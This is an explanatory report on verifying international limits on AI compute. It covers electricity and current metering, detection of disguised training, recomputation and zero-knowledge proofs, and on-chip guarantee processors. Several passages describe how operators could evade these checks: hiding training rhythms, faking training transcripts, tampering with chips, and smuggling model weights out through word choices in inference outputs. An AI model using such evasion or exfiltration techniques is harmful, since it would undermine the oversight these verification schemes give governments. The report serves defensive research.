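To enforce a cap, the verifier must also work out how much computation each chip has done. Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to be the hardest sign to disguise, because training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. But this ratio is per token, and the verifier may not know how many tokens the chip has processed.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect electricity meter could miss. They assume that the operator declares some work and that the verifier can confirm that it really ran. The total energy used is then

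*E* = *r*₁*C*₁ + *r*₂*C*₂ + *E*₀

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the average energy that each kind of operation uses, and *E*₀ is the energy used for everything else, such as cooling and keeping the chip switched on. The meter measures only *E*.

A verifier can't identify undeclared work just by subtracting the energy used by declared work from the total, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data, the clock speed and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. On an Nvidia A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured values from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules per operation. For the 16-bit format alone, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

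The verifier can raise an alarm only if the total is more than honest work could have used. An operator whose declared work uses less than that maximum can spend the difference on hidden work:

*C*₂ ≤ [(highest *r*₁ − lowest *r*₁) × *C*₁ + range of *E*₀] ÷ lowest *r*₂

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. More declared work can mask more energy use but leaves less time, so the most computation can be hidden at an intermediate amount of declared work. On the A100, this occurs when declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. If the hidden work uses an 8-bit format, which runs twice as fast, the remaining 58% of the time is enough for 2 × 0.58 = 1.16 times as many operations as the chip could do at 16 bits in the whole period, and the meter could miss all of them.

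This upper limit assumes that every unknown favours the operator at once, which may be impossible in practice. The team therefore also ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one with hidden work and one without, and hid 41% of the chip's capacity. The true worst case for this chip should lie between 41% and 116% of its capacity.

The verifier can reduce the upper limit if it knows more. Each row of this table adds a condition to those above it:

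| Condition | Upper limit on hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The verifier knows the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| It re-runs the declared work to measure its energy use, and knows the chip's clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations use at least as much energy as those in two realistic AI workloads | 0.071 |
| The chip is in use throughout, which narrows the range of *E*₀ | 0.059 |

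The lower figures are much less reliable than the first. Kimpson and colleagues know of no ready-to-use method for a verifier to confirm the clock speed, and without one the limit in the second row returns to about 1. The third row depends on an assumption about what the operator wants to compute. The measurements also came from the chip's own energy counter, and an external meter would be less precise because it would include cooling and power-conversion losses.

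Even a hidden share of 0.059 could matter in a large data centre. If the same share applied to 100,000 chips, an operator could hide the work of 5,900 chips, or of 41,000 at a share of 0.41. The team does not claim that the result scales this way, because an operator with many chips can choose how to divide the declared work among them. Still, an electricity meter alone looks inadequate for checking a cap on total FLOP.

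### Metering a whole data centre

The same three researchers had more success detecting training from the pattern of power use over time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* considers a single meter on the supply to a whole building, which would be easier to install and protect than a probe on each chip. The researchers had no measurements from a large data centre, so they simulated one. Its main job was either training or inference, with several small training and fine-tuning runs in the background.

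The meter checks for training's cycle of calculation and communication, which repeats about once a second. The cycle speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links become congested, so a simple test for a strong signal at one frequency can miss it. In the simulation, this test detected 98% of training with a steady rhythm, but only 23% when the rhythm typically varied by 0.4 cycles per second.

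The team therefore adapted a method used in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves. A computer divides five minutes of readings into overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures the strength of each frequency in every frame. It then looks for a path through the frames that stays on a strong signal without jumping around too much:

score = (total strength along the path − total change in frequency) ÷ number of frames

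Strength is the logarithm of how far a frequency stands out from the middle of the range in its frame, and the program counts changes in steps of 1/16 Hz. Training scores high because its rhythm drifts slowly. Inference spreads its power over many frequencies, so even the best path scores low.

This method detected at least 96% of undisguised training with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needed only two power readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

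The researchers also simulated eight types of disguise at 46 settings, and the method detected at least 95% of training at 43 of those settings. The only disguise that worked well was making the training rhythm extremely irregular. Its strongest form hid 73% of five-minute windows, but a verifier that combined a whole day's results detected 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run.

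This disguise did not slow the chips down, but it made training less efficient. When the team tried it on a real 30-million-parameter model, they needed 93% more computation to reach the same result, or 81% more after they adjusted the training settings to suit the disguise. Nobody knows whether the increase would be similar for a model thousands of times larger.

Energy storage equipment between the chips and the meter could defeat the method completely by smoothing out the power swings, though the team did not simulate this. Data centres may install such equipment to help the electricity grid, so its presence would not prove cheating. The verifier could respond by placing a meter between the equipment and the chips, or on the equipment itself, which would have to charge and discharge in time with the training.

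The method detects any regular rhythm, so all five non-training loads mentioned earlier triggered it. Some legitimate inference may also trigger it, such as bulk testing of a model or servers that only read prompts. Small training runs have a rhythm too. If a rule allowed small runs, the verifier would still have to find out how large each one was, and the team's other paper suggests that power measurements are not a good way to do that.

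The training simulation is based on published measurements, but the researchers devised the inference simulation themselves and have not compared it with a real service. If real inference is more regular than they assume, the false-alarm rate will be higher than 1%.

### From one chip to a cluster

The largest physical experiment described here used eight GPUs, while a frontier training run may use 100,000. In one respect, small experiments probably make detection look harder than it is. A single chip exchanges no gradients with others, so its training rhythm is weak. On one A100, the rhythm changed the power by only about 0.4%, compared with the 30% drop expected in a cluster. When *N* chips train together, their combined rhythm also grows in proportion to *N*, while unrelated fluctuations grow only with the square root of *N*. With 10,000 chips, the rhythm would stand out 100 times more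 clearly than with one. This helps a meter on the whole building but does not make a probe on one chip more accurate.

In other respects, a cluster is harder to monitor because it runs a wider mix of jobs and the operator can decide which chips do which work. Rahman and Tajdari did not test inference services with many simultaneous users, which are common in real data centres. The largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters, and the largest in the probe experiment had 21 billion. Frontier models are often much larger, and developers divide them among chips in ways that a single server cannot reproduce.

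A classifier also has to work on chips other than those it learned from. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one H200, so they cannot say how well their method would work on another. When Rahman and Tajdari trained a telemetry classifier on eight types of GPU, it was more than 99% accurate on a ninth. When they trained it on a single consumer GPU, its accuracy on data-centre chips was often below 50%. All nine types were made by Nvidia, so a treaty that covered Google's or Huawei's chips would need new experiments.

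A training run lasts for weeks or months, which gives the verifier many chances to detect it. If each window has an independent chance *d* of detection, the chance of missing a run in all of *n* windows is

(1 − *d*)ⁿ

The hardest telemetry disguise had a detection rate of 42.6%. If the results from each window were independent, its chance of escaping ten windows in a row would be only about 0.4%. But they may not be independent, since a disguise that works once may keep working for the same reason. In the data-centre simulation, 13% of the runs with the strongest disguise were still undetected after a full day, or 288 five-minute windows. In almost all of these runs, the evidence was not accumulating at all, so watching for longer would not have helped.

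Kimpson, Baker and Graham plan to test their method on real training across many GPUs with an external meter, but they do not yet have the equipment.

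## Checking that declared work is the work done

A classifier has to recognise training however the operator disguises it. Verification is easier if the operator must declare every job in advance, because any undeclared work is then a violation, whether or not it looks like training. The verifier can check a declaration by repeating part of the work, requiring a mathematical proof that it was done, or comparing the chip's electrical current with recordings of the declared job.

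### Shavit's protocol

Shavit designed his protocol for training runs. Each chip's firmware (its built-in software) pauses work at random moments and copies the model parameters in memory to the operator's storage. The timing has to be random, or the operator could swap in harmless parameters just before each snapshot. Each snapshot holds only that chip's share of the model. The firmware also computes a hash, a short code that practically no other data would produce, and either keeps it on the chip or sends a signed copy to a server that the verifier trusts. The operator can't later change its account of what was in memory. In Shavit's example, each chip takes a snapshot only about once every ten days, because the rest of the cluster may have to wait each time.

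Next, the operator supplies a training transcript that explains each snapshot. It contains the settings and random seed, the training data in the order used, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model saved during training. Two different runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same millions of parameters, so the transcript of a harmless run should not match a snapshot from a forbidden one. The operator needs a transcript for small runs too, because a snapshot alone does not show the size of the run.

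The verifier then tests the transcript by recomputing parts of it. It picks several pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, loads the earlier one, repeats the training steps that led to the later one, and checks that

‖*W* − *W*′‖ < ε

where *W* is the operator's later checkpoint, *W*′ is the recomputed one, ‖ ‖ is the distance between the two sets of parameters, and ε is the difference that the verifier will tolerate. This should expose invented checkpoints, as well as data or settings that the operator did not really use.

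Shavit took this last step from Proof of Learning, a 2021 method for proving who trained a model. Recomputing the whole run would take as much compute as the original. Recomputing even a few segments would expose the operator's secrets, so he proposes a "trusted cluster", an isolated set of chips that both sides trust. The operator first hands over only hashes of the transcript, then loads the real files into the cluster. The verifier can also use the cluster to check whether the run followed the rule, for example by adding up the FLOP or testing the finished model.

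### Why honest runs do not match exactly

Recomputing a segment rarely gives exactly the same parameters, because computers round their results. Suppose a chip keeps four significant digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, it rounds 1,000.4 down to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8, which it rounds up to 1,001. The order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software and how many examples the chip processes together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a language model was given the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and produced 80 different answers.

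In training, each step starts from the result of the one before, so small differences grow. The verifier will accuse honest operators if the tolerance ε is too small, and a dishonest operator will have room to alter the run if it is too large. *PoTS* (2025), a method for finding hidden behaviours that a trainer has planted in a model, sets ε by experiment. The auditor trains its own copies with different randomness, measures how far apart they end up, and flags a run that differs by more than a chosen quantile of those distances. The auditor checks individual steps during training, so it can catch a deviation early.

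Developers can also remove much of the noise. Karvonen and colleagues describe software that gives identical results no matter how many requests a chip handles at once, as long as the model, the program and the type of chip stay the same. A trusted cluster would then need the same types of chip as the operator.

### Faked transcripts

An operator could report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last finished, to keep every run below a cap. Shavit would prevent this by requiring the starting parameters to come from a known random-number generator and a short seed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists other tricks that researchers have studied, including joining records of different jobs, leaving out or adding data, and choosing artificial data or unusual starting parameters that make a fake run produce the right result.

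Choi and others responded in 2023 with a set of checks called proof of training data. For example, the order of the data must be verifiably random, and each checkpoint must show signs of having memorised the most recent training data. These checks address false data, starting points and checkpoints, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that the research did not consider malicious code.

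Shavit also suggests that the operator commit to its data and settings before training starts. At that point the operator does not know what parameters the run will produce or when the chip will take a snapshot, so it can't prepare a fake transcript to match. Committing in advance is hard for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because much of the data is generated during training.

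No one has proved any of these protocols secure, and researchers have broken the original version of Proof of Learning. A treaty verifier also faces a richer opponent than that method assumed, since a state might spend more on faking a transcript than on the forbidden run. Shavit's best hope is that the verifier keeps some of its tests secret, so that the operator has to commit to a transcript without knowing every test it must pass.

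*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies the same ideas to customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The company records hashes during training and seals the record before the customer chooses which steps to recompute. If the company knew the choice in advance, it could do only those steps honestly. In the full design, the random choice comes from a public source. The main version that the researchers tested generated it locally and did not prove that the training examples belonged to the declared dataset. Rival states would probably insist on both a public source of randomness and proof that the examples came from the declared dataset.

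### What recomputation would cost

The cost depends mainly on how often the operator saves a checkpoint. Take the earlier run of 100,000 H100s for 145 days, and assume that:

- the operator saves a checkpoint every hour, which gives 3,480 segments;
- the verifier recomputes 100 of them, chosen at random;
- recomputing a segment takes as much chip time as the original; and
- an hour on one chip costs $2.50.

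Recomputing each segment takes 100,000 chip-hours, so checking 100 segments takes 10 million chip-hours and costs $25 million. The original run took 348 million chip-hours and cost $870 million, so the check adds 2.9% to both. A trusted cluster of 5,000 H100s would need 83 days to finish it. The verifier would have a 95% chance of recomputing at least one false segment if 3% of the segments were false, but a 2.9% chance if only one were.

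With a checkpoint every six minutes, checking 100 segments would cost only $2.5 million and take about eight days. But if each checkpoint is 10 terabytes, the operator would have to store about 350 petabytes instead of 35. Shavit thinks operators would accept a 1% overhead much more easily than a 20% one, and on these assumptions the computing overhead is closer to 1%. The size of the trusted cluster may be a bigger problem. A cluster of 5,000 chips divides the arithmetic differently from one of 100,000, so ε would have to allow for the extra rounding differences.

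### Recomputing inference outputs

Inference is easier to repeat because each answer depends only on the finished model, the prompt and some random numbers. To choose the next token, many systems add random noise to the model's score for each candidate and pick the highest total:

total = score + *T* × noise

where *T*, the temperature, controls how much the randomness matters. The noise comes from a seed. A verifier with the model, prompt and seed can therefore work out which token should have won.

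Karvonen and colleagues feed the finished answer into a trusted copy of the model. The copy processes every position at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating the answer token by token. More than 98% of tokens match exactly. For the rest, the verifier measures how far the operator's token scored below the token it expected, then averages this gap over many tokens.

The researchers tested three models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, and measured detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly detect when an operator had substituted a cheaper version of the model with parameters compressed to 4 bits. Detecting smaller changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the researchers treated results from both A100s and H200s as honest, differences between the chips hid the smallest changes to the 30-billion-parameter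 model, such as a slightly higher temperature. The check adds no overhead for the operator, and the verifier needs to repeat only a random sample of answers.

A second version compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations and detects 4-bit compression from two tokens. But it shows only that the model processed the text, so an operator could produce the text some other way and then run it through the model.

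*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) uses the same comparison to detect hidden model data. Someone who controls an inference server could hide a model's parameters in its answers by slightly changing the choice of words. Rounding noise still leaves a little room for this, but on a 30-billion-parameter model the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the answers could carry. At that limit, stealing a one-terabyte model from a server that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The abstract gives the false-alarm rate as below 1%, while the main text gives 0.01%.

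Rinberg and colleagues assume that the verification server is honest, that nobody can alter the log or predict which answers the verifier will check, and that data can leave only through the answers. A company might meet these conditions in its own data centre, but a state would have to persuade its rival that it had met them. Even if the answers are genuine, the chips could also have done other work. A server that answers at half its maximum speed could use its spare capacity for training, so the verifier would have to compare the number of tokens with what the chips could produce.

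### Recording traffic for later replay

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose making hidden work less useful by stopping its results from leaving the data centre. All outside connections would pass through a gateway that computes hashes of the traffic and sends only these to the verifier, while the operator keeps the original data. The verifier later picks some of the hashes, and the operator has to load the matching data into a secure facility that repeats the work. The researchers calculate that 3,200 such challenges would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that misreported 0.1% of its records, however much traffic there was.

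The gateway also has to remove messages hidden in how data is sent. It overwrites the parts of each packet's header that a sender could choose freely, using random numbers that both sides contribute to. It releases packets on a fixed schedule so the gaps between them carry no information. Optical splitters give each side a copy of the light signals, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other.

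The answers could still carry hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues use Rinberg and colleagues' result to estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden data would total 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The 200-day estimate assumed far less traffic, so the check is much weaker at a large data centre. The best remedy is to remove the rounding noise. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that does this for a frontier model with little apparent loss of speed.

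The gateway is still a design, and the researchers have not measured its detection rate or tested a model on it. A simulation in Python handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. They expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months with relatively cheap parts. The gateway would not stop an operator from training a model and using it inside the building, so the researchers are also working on similar recorders for the links between chips.

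Scher and Thiergart also describe using those links to prevent training when an operator declares inference. The operator could place the early layers of a model on one group of chips and the later layers on another, and the network would let data flow only from the first group to the second. This would block the backward pass that training requires. It would probably require custom equipment, and they do not know how easily an operator could get around it.

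### Zero-knowledge proofs

An operator can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a calculation gave a particular result without revealing the model or the data. Producing the proof takes a lot of extra computation on the operator's chips, but the verifier can check it quickly without repeating the calculation. If the cryptography is sound, faking a proof is practically impossible, so the verifier doesn't need a trusted cluster or a tolerance for rounding.

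The main obstacle is the amount of computation that proofs require. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model, after 986 seconds of preparation. Proving is still slow on ordinary processors. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, took about 525 seconds for 16 tokens. GPUs have made proving much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports proofs that take 41 to 50 times as long as the inference. For a prompt of about 4,000 tokens and a 16-token answer, the inference took 1.86 seconds and the proof cost 6.4 cents. The GPU's memory limits how much text one proof can cover.

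At that rate, an operator that proved 1% of its inference would need 41% to 50% more computing power, while recomputing the same 1% would add no more than about 1%. Proofs therefore make most sense where the two sides can't agree on a trusted cluster.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the computation needed by proving only a random selection of a model's layers. The method worked on Llama-2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, but this was a single run, and cheating in an unselected layer would go undetected.

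Proving training is much harder than proving inference. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training is far more complex, lasts much longer, often involves randomness, and builds each step on the last. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the trainer changes only small add-ons to the model, which limits the work, but still has to prove every step before combining the proofs into a single short one. The method in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves only how a checkpoint performs on a test that the auditor chooses. That could support a rule about what a model can do, but a cap on training compute would need another method.

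| Method | Cost | Error rate | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing inference | One fast pass over each sampled answer | Almost perfect detection of 4-bit compression within 300 tokens, judged at a 1% false-alarm rate | 30 billion parameters |
| Recording traffic | A few months' work for a demonstration | Not measured | None |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | 41 to 50 times the inference for a full proof | Practically zero for a full proof, higher if it covers only some layers | 70 billion parameters, with sampled layers |

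### Comparing current with the declared job

All these methods need either access to the model or the operator's cooperation to produce proofs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tests a simpler check that needs only a current probe and earlier recordings of the permitted work. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200, which ran a 168-million-parameter language model. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle.

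Kimpson fitted a program called an isolation forest to recordings of this work alone. The program repeatedly splits the recordings at random values, and a window of current is unusual if it takes few splits to separate it from the rest. He used separate recordings of generation and idling to set the alarm threshold so that 5% of their five-second windows exceeded it. The monitor raises an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold, so that a single odd window doesn't trigger it.

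Kimpson then disguised training in five ways, such as alternating it with inference, running both at once, or making its timing irregular. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows for each disguise, although he had given it no examples of training. Like his classifier, it detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden within declared text generation, with a median delay of three seconds. In 47 of these episodes, an alarm was already on when the training began.

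The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the chip was idle for most of that time. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. The monitor raised no false alarms during text generation, but the test included less than half an hour of it, so the true rate for that work could be as high as 6.3 an hour. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. Ordinary scientific computing kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time, which is correct if the operator has promised not to run it.

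Kimpson compares the recordings to the templates used in nuclear warhead verification, where inspectors measure a warhead they accept as genuine and compare others with it. The hard part is establishing that the first warhead is genuine, because if the owner supplies a fake, similar fakes will also pass. An operator could similarly corrupt the recordings by secretly training while the verifier records the permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the threshold, the monitor stopped detecting the best-disguised training. It also raised no extra false alarms that might have warned the verifier.

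An honest mistake can have the same effect. When the recordings used to set the threshold included idle time but those used to train the program did not, the monitor missed all 188 episodes. When a type of work was missing from both sets, the monitor usually raised constant alarms, which the verifier would at least notice. Kimpson recommends supervising the recordings and regularly testing the monitor with known training that closely resembles the declared work. More obvious training is a poor test because the monitor with the 90 seconds of added training still flagged over 99% of it.

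The verifier also has to record on several days, because with a short reference from one session, the detector wrongly flagged 29% of text generation from other days. A commercial service runs many models under changing demand, and Kimpson did not test how many recordings it would need. He also left out the disguise that worked best in the earlier studies, light fine-tuning mixed with inference, and did not adapt any disguise to his detector. The study shows that the comparison can work on one chip with a short list of permitted jobs, a setup closer to a dedicated inference server than to a research cluster.

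### Work on undeclared chips

Even with an honest transcript, Shavit's scheme can show only that the chips an operator allows the verifier to monitor did not take part in a forbidden run. He would exempt some chips at first, because the firmware cannot reliably tell AI training from jobs such as climate modelling, and then press operators to let more of them be monitored over time.

An operator could therefore declare 100,000 chips, account for every hour of their work and pass every check, while 20,000 undeclared chips in another building completed the example run in two years. Only the search for undeclared chips could find those 20,000.

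## Metering on the chip and protecting it from tampering

To check a cap on training, a verifier has to add up the FLOP of each run, which is hard to do accurately from outside the chip. Kimpson and colleagues showed that an electricity meter could miss a large share of a chip's work. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, there is "no simple way" to deduce a chip's rate of computation, even with external sensors.

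The verifier could instead count the hours each chip was active and assume that it ran at full speed. But a developer whose chips averaged 40% of their peak speed would then appear to have used two and a half times as much computation as it did. It would be better for the chip to count its own operations and report the total in a form that the operator cannot alter.

### From factory key to signed report

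A credible report depends on a chain of trust:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip its own private key, which should never leave the chip, and records the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, built-in code checks that the manufacturer has signed the firmware and refuses to load anything else. This is called secure boot.
3. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with the private key, along with any meter readings.
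4. The verifier uses the public key to check that the report came from that chip and that nobody has changed it, then compares the hash with that of the approved software.

Without secure boot, an operator could install firmware that halved the count, and the reading would still carry a valid signature. The signature shows only where a reading came from, so it also cannot correct for an inaccurate meter.

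Nvidia's H100 already has much of this chain, as Samar Ansari of the University of Chester describes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Nvidia fuses keys into the chip at manufacture, the chip accepts only signed firmware, and the host computer's main processor can check a signed report from the GPU. These features are part of "confidential computing", which lets customers keep their data secret from the cloud company that runs the hardware. Computation runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that other software on the machine cannot read or change.

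Ansari wrote in April 2026 that confidential computing did not yet support work across several GPUs, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have at least partly solved this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the links between its GPUs. Each GPU releases its encryption keys only after signed reports from both the GPU and the main processor have been checked. This protects the GPUs in one system, but a frontier training run may need thousands of systems.

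*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, warns that anyone who compromises the protected environment on the host's main processor also effectively undermines the GPU's protection.

Even a perfect chain would prove only which software the chip loaded. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of confidential computing, points out that this would not prove the software was correct. An operator could also run permitted jobs with the approved software, then restart the chips without it to train a forbidden model. The rule would have to require signed reports covering all of a chip's working time, not just the jobs the operator chose to report.

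### What Nvidia's chips already count

According to Ansari, the H100 has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic to other GPUs and the host. Engineers already use such counters to measure how efficiently their chips run. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) estimates how much of a chip's capacity a job uses by combining the chip's clock speed with the activity of its matrix-multiplication circuits. The method requires no changes to the job's software.

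That estimate is a percentage that does not depend on the number format, so a verifier would still need to know the format to calculate FLOP. On an A100, for example, full use means 156 trillion operations a second in one common format and 312 trillion in another.

A meter's designers also have to decide what it should count. O'Gara and colleagues report co-author James Petrie's argument for counting clock cycles, which are fairly easy to track and hard to falsify. But a cycle in which the chip waits for data counts the same as a cycle in which it does arithmetic, so this meter would also overstate the computing done by an inefficient developer. Counting several quantities would make false readings easier to spot.

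A FLOP counter can give a higher total than the standard 6*ND* formula. To save memory traffic, developers sometimes discard intermediate results and calculate them again later, and only the counter includes the repeated work. A treaty would have to specify which total its cap applied to.

Today's counters have three main shortcomings as evidence. First, Nvidia built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against an adversary because software can reach them through the firmware. Second, the H100's signed report describes its configuration, such as its firmware and security mode, but does not certify a running total of its work. Third, each counter covers only one chip, and a run may use 100,000. The accuracy of some readings is also unknown. Kimpson and colleagues found that Nvidia's documentation gives no accuracy figure for the A100's energy counter.

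Ansari suggests adapting the existing counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies are likely to cooperate. For a treaty, Ansari recommends moving the meter to a separate processor inside a protective enclosure.

### The guarantee processor

The best-known design of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple set out the concept in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains how engineers might build it.

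All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through a small "guarantee processor". It encrypts what leaves the chip and controls which other chips can read it, so it can identify which chips are working together. It can then sign a statement such as "this model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train" without revealing the exact figure, the code or the data. The same hardware could also enforce limits.

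Separating the two processors makes the system easier to trust. An AI chip is extremely complex and full of trade secrets, but the guarantee processor can be simple enough for its designers to publish the whole design. Inspectors could scan a random sample of processors and compare them with the published design. Governments that remain suspicious could also install processors from several manufacturers and have them check one another's results.

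The guarantee processor still needs a way to track what the AI chip has done. It could read the chip's counters, examine the instructions sent to it, or estimate the work from its power use. In a more ambitious version, the developer would have to declare each operation, and the processor would recompute random parts of the results. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to be fast enough to check one of a Blackwell chip's 192 main processing units.

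Petrie and Aarne estimate that a full record of declared operations would grow by 10 kilobytes a second for each chip, so a run on 100,000 chips would add a gigabyte a second. A FLOP count can be much smaller.

### Adding up a run without counting twice

Chips in a training run constantly exchange results, which makes it easy to count the same work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. Chip B does another 1,000 and returns its result with a total of 3,000. If chip A adds that total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000 operations.

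Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate entry for every chip. At the start of a run, the operator turns each chip off and on again to clear its memory, and its guarantee processor sets its count to zero. Whenever the chip sends data, the processor attaches its whole log. The receiving processor adds any chips that are new to it and, for those already listed, keeps the higher figure. The total is then

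total FLOP = *f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ

where *f*ᵢ is the highest count received for chip *i*. In the example, chip A's log would list 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for chip B. A log covering a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

An operator could try to get around this by finishing one run, saving the model and loading it into a "new" run as ordinary data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect outside data and sign its hash, or the processor could accept only data whose hash had been on record for some time. They calculate that if each run had to stop at 10²⁶ FLOP and its results could not re-enter the system for three months, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in stages would take at least 30 months.

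The log leaves out work whose results the chip never sends on, such as failed attempts to generate synthetic training data. It also relies on an accurate count from each chip, which Petrie and Aarne assume without testing. If every chip's meter reads 20% too low, the total will also be 20% too low.

### Retrofitting and prototypes

Building the guarantee processor into new AI chips would be the most secure option but also the slowest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development. That makes 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers begin work.

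To save time, Petrie and Aarne would put the guarantee processor in the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Data centres can replace these cards without touching the AI chips, and modern cards already contain programmable processors and encryption circuits. They think an outside team could develop a working system for $10 million to $100 million. If it proved easy to integrate, data centres could start using it within two to four years.

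However, a network card handles only part of the traffic. In Nvidia's NVL72 system, 72 GPUs exchange data over their own fast links, and only traffic to other racks goes through the network cards. Another option is for the card to read the GPUs' memory directly, but when Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia's confidential computing blocked outside devices from doing this. They also warn that a sophisticated operator might be able to falsify what the card reads. Large cloud companies also have their own network equipment, which would be expensive to replace.

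There is little published evidence of working hardware. Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype from before April 2025, but it covers only a small part of the design, taking high-resolution power measurements. A year later, Ansari still classed on-chip metering and flexHEG as technically plausible but without working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks very unlikely for the full design. The four designers say they are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules.

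### When the owner is the attacker

Chip makers designed confidential computing for customers who rent a machine and do not want the cloud company's software to read their data. These customers still trust the cloud company not to attack the hardware physically, and the company has good commercial reasons not to. *AMD SEV-SNP* states this assumption explicitly.

Under a treaty, the company or state that holds the chips may be the one cheating. It can open the servers in private, buy spare chips to practise on, and take as long as it likes. No customer will complain if the protection fails. A cheater could also use electron microscopes to image a chip's circuits and focused ion beams to alter them, and O'Gara and colleagues note that both tools are getting cheaper.

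In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access could extract secrets from commercial protected-computing systems, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that fixing the underlying weakness will require hardware changes. The makers say their products do not promise to prevent such attacks, although *AMD SEV-SNP* reports that AMD has begun to narrow this exclusion. Nvidia also does not promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

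This is reasonable for ordinary customers, whose servers are in guarded buildings, but it does not help a treaty verifier, because the guards work for the prover. Many governance prototypes have the same weakness. *PAL\*M* (2026), for example, uses an Intel processor and an H100 to produce signed claims about the properties of AI models, but it excludes physical attacks such as swapping the GPU.

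A protective enclosure is meant to fill this gap. Banks and other organisations already use tamper-resistant devices to protect encryption keys, and the US government certifies them under the FIPS 140 standard. Petrie and Aarne found only four products with the highest rating. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think states could probably defeat today's best enclosures, and they do not know what it would cost per device.

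AI chips are also harder to enclose. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure needs openings for air or coolant, or a wall that conducts heat very well. The chips need repairs too. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones. A technician who can open the enclosure to replace a part can also tamper with it. One solution would be to seal many chips together with a few spares, but an attacker would then need to open only one enclosure to reach them all.

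### Is tamper evidence enough?

Ansari argues that governance hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, and that the right standard depends on the adversary:

- **Companies** will mostly attack the software, so existing protections such as secure boot may be enough to make cheating cost more than compliance.
- **Well-funded non-state groups** can also carry out some physical attacks, so the hardware needs stronger protection.
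- **States** can probably break into any individual chip, so the aim should be to ensure that they leave evidence for inspectors to find.

Ansari compares the standard for states to nuclear inspection and argues that altering thousands of chips one by one would be impractical even for a state. Petrie and Aarne agree that tamper evidence is enough for verification, but they want stronger protection for hardware that also enforces rules.

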